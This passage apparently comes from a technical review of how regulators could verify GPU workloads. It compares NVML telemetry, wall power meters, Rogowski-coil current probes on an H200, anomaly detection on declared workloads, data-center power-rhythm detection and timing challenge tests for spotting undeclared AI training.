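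A monitoring agent inside a confidential virtual machine would probably have only NVML's basic readings, because the hardware counters are off in full confidential mode. Attestation could show that the machine loaded the approved agent, but the customer would also have to be unable to replace it after launch. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats this mode covers, and a regulator checking the owner of a data center would have to worry about those attacks.

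*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that this kind of workload verification still needs research and development. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware "do not yet exist".

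### A power meter at the wall

The simplest independent measurement is the electricity a computer draws from the wall. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 into a consumer smart plug and compared the plug's readings with NVML's, once a second, during 49 runs. For an idle baseline and 12 ordinary workloads, which gave 3,698 pairs of readings, the best-fitting line was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 W

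An extra watt on NVML's reading therefore came with about one extra watt at the wall, so NVML's power figures are broadly right. The match is too loose to detect small errors, because individual readings typically fell about 38 watts from the line. When the GPU was idle, NVML reported 22 watts and the plug meter 48, while the formula would give 97 at the plug. The slope is also a little low. A desktop power supply loses roughly a tenth of its input as heat, so an accurate GPU sensor should give a slope of about 1.1. NVML may slightly overstate changes in power on this card, or small timing differences between the two meters may have flattened the line.

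Over all 49 runs the slope was 1.50, mainly because some runs also kept the CPU busy, which adds to the wall meter's reading but not to NVML's. A wall meter can therefore reveal activity that GPU telemetry misses, but it can't show which component used the power. In a server with eight GPUs, it would give one total for all of them. The comparison also checked only one of the detector's nine inputs, on one consumer card.

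### A current probe on an H200

Gargiulo and Kulp measured much closer to the chip. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that responds to the magnetic field of a changing current, around the cables that supply an H200 NVL, and took nearly 10 million readings a second. The coil can't measure average power, because it doesn't respond to changes slower than 34 Hz or to a steady current of any size.

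The 930 recordings last five seconds each:

| Work | What the researchers recorded | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 language models, each trained in three ways | 510 |
| Inference | The same 17 models | 170 |
| Non-AI work | 25 workloads, including an idle GPU | 250 |

The models had 4 to 21 billion weights, and the researchers reloaded each one for every recording. They reduced each recording to 30 features that don't depend on the signal's absolute size, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how regularly its strength rose and fell. A two-stage random forest, like the one Rahman and Tajdari propose, then correctly labeled 97% of recordings from models left out of its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

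The optimizer update stands out in the current signal because it is limited by memory, unlike the large matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes. The signal stays fairly even during those multiplications, but it drops sharply for a moment during the update, and most of what remains is below 10 kHz. The signal is also weak when the GPU is idle, but it then consists mainly of high-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone, so its frequencies distinguish a pause from an update.

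An update of about 20 milliseconds, like the one estimated for Llama-3.2-3B, disappears in a one-second average, but the probe takes about 200,000 readings in that time.

Such a high rate was unnecessary, so cheaper equipment could do nearly as well. Almost all the signal lies below 20 kHz, and the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 94.6%, although it fell to 92.1% at one rate in between.

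The 97% depends on favorable conditions. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, whereas a large training run with ten-second steps would produce many five-second windows without one. The inference recordings covered only prefill, at the same batch size as training. Prefill is harder to distinguish from training because it closely resembles a forward pass, but the test leaves out decode. The non-AI workloads were mostly single operations such as sorting or a Fourier transform, not complete scientific programs. All the recordings came from one card.

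Kimpson later analyzed the same recordings with 25 features at 200,000 readings a second and got 91% accuracy. The original study reached 95% at a slightly lower rate, so the sampling rate alone doesn't explain the difference. The choice of features or how the data was reduced probably matters too.

### Recognizing only the permitted work

A classifier like this needs examples of training. Kimpson instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This check suits an agreement that requires an operator to declare everything it runs.

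The experiment also used an H200 NVL with a Rogowski coil and produced 23.4 hours of recordings. Kimpson trained an isolation forest, the same method that Unveil uses to find faults, only on the permitted work (decode, prefill and idle time). The threshold was the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of decode and idle time. Alarms followed the three-out-of-five rule.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, even though it was developed without any examples of training. On the main test day, it detected all 188 training periods that counted toward the result. The median detection delay was three seconds, though 47 of the periods began while an earlier alarm was still on.

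Kimpson also reports just one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Of this time, 8.35 hours were idle and only 28.5 minutes were decode. The single alarm came during idle time. No alarms in 28.5 minutes is weak evidence of a low rate for real serving. If alarms occur at random, the 95% upper limit is roughly

3 / 0.475 hours = 6.3 alarms per hour

or about 150 a day. The idle result is better but still not good enough for a large fleet. One alarm in 8.35 hours corresponds to nearly 2,900 a day across a thousand idle GPUs, although an estimate based on one alarm is very uncertain.

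The check needs reference recordings of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the check flagged every prefill window. The signal also changes from day to day. Using a reference based on a few minutes of decode, the check flagged 11% of windows from the rest of the same run but 29% from other days, so a verifier would need to record on several days.

An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. During undeclared non-AI work the alarm was on 99.8% of the time, and the scores for that work overlapped with those for training. The check also flagged a program that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts questions but doesn't establish a violation.

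All the AI work in this experiment used one small model with 168 million weights on one GPU. A commercial service may run dozens of much larger models with constantly changing traffic, and each model would need its own recordings. Nobody has tested how well the check works with that many permitted workloads, or measured the cost of recording them all.

### One fast signal or nine slow ones

The probe and NVML telemetry have almost opposite strengths:

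| | NVML telemetry | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 9 | 1 |
| Numbers in a five-second window | 45 | About 49 million |
| Average power, memory in use, temperature | Yes | No |
| Individual optimizer updates | Usually lost in the average | Visible |
| Installation | Software on the machine | Hardware on each GPU's power cables |
| Tested on | Nine GPU models | One H200 |
| Who can alter the readings | Whoever controls the software | Whoever can reach the probe |

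The probe is fast enough to capture the phases of a step directly, but it measures only one current. That current doesn't reveal how full the memory is or how much data crosses PCIe, and it excludes the power that the card draws through its PCIe slot. NVML covers more of the machine's state but blurs anything shorter than a second. The reported accuracies, 98% for NVML and 97% for the probe, don't show which approach is better, because the two studies used different workloads and Rahman and Tajdari's NVML figure is for two classes, training or not, while the probe's is for three.

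Deliberately disguised training is harder to detect with either approach, though disguising it usually slows the training down.

Cost may matter more than accuracy for a large cluster. At two bytes per reading, a probe running at full speed produces about 1.7 TB a day per GPU. At 200,000 readings a second this falls to 35 GB, and a small computer beside the probe could reduce it much further by keeping only the features. But 10,000 GPUs would still need 10,000 probes, and someone would have to guard them. A verifier might put probes on a random sample of GPUs and use telemetry for the rest.

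Gargiulo and Kulp suggest combining telemetry with measurements of electrical current. A verifier could, for example, check whether the current drops when the telemetry shows a drop in activity. Checking NVML's average power would require a different meter, because the Rogowski coil doesn't measure steady current.

### Meters for a whole data center

A meter on the cable into a rack or building is easier to install and protect, but it measures the combined power of many machines. The brief optimizer update isn't visible in that total, but the alternation between computing and exchanging gradients can be, because all the GPUs in a large training run alternate together.

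Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that looks for this rhythm in a data center's power draw. In a real run, steps speed up and slow down slightly as hardware heats up or one GPU falls behind, so searching for a single fixed frequency can fail. Their detector uses a technique from sonar to track the frequency as it drifts. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

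The simulated data center was a fairly easy case, because one job accounted for 90% of the peak AI power. The researchers also had to assume how strongly inference power fluctuates, since they had no measurements from a real facility. The detector responds to any regular cycle of the right length, whether or not training causes it.

Power is much less useful for measuring the amount of computation. In principle the calculation is simple:

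operations = (total energy − overhead energy) / energy per operation

But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, none of which a power meter shows. Kimpson and colleagues took measurements on A100s and found that power data alone could leave room for undeclared computation equal to 116% of the GPU's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they define capacity in the declared number format, and undeclared work could use a faster one. With the strictest extra checks, which included rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%, which would be the capacity of 590 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000.

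### Timing test computations

Monfared and colleagues propose a method that needs neither a probe nor the GPU's counters. A verifier sends the GPU a small computation and times the answer. If other work is using the same part of the chip, the answer takes longer. Each request includes a new random number so that the GPU can't prepare the answer in advance. The researchers tried four kinds of computation on T4 and H100 GPUs:

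| Test | What slows it down | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a number with a particular hash | Work that uses memory and the ordinary cores | Varies widely |
| Long chain of squarings, each using the last result | Work on the ordinary cores | Predictable |
| Search that uses large matrix multiplications | Work on the tensor cores | Varies widely |
| Hash of data stored in GPU memory | Another program displacing the data | Jumps if the data has moved |

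The two searches end when the GPU finds a valid answer by chance, so their times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. Measuring the average time to within about 10% therefore takes around 100 searches.

The matrix test uses matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. If the GPU reports that A × B = C, the verifier can check the answer without repeating the multiplication by picking a random list of numbers x and testing whether A × (B × x) equals C × x. Five such checks take about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication and would miss a wrong answer at most 3% of the time. On an H100, larger language models slowed this test more.

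The memory test gave the clearest results. The verifier first stores 60 GB of random data in the GPU's memory, then asks for a hash of it at an unpredictable moment. If the data has been moved to the host computer, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe. On the H100 this added more than 350 milliseconds. The delay revealed a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, which left too little room for the data.

All four tests have substantial drawbacks. When run continuously, the first three raised power use and slowed the language model running alongside them. The memory test barely affected speed, but it occupies 60 GB, leaving the customer only a quarter of an 80 GB H100's memory.

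These tests measure load, not the type of work. Training and prefill both keep the tensor cores busy, so both would delay the matrix test. Monfared and colleagues didn't set thresholds or report false-positive and false-negative rates. The method seems best suited to narrower questions, such as whether a GPU is idle when its owner says it is.
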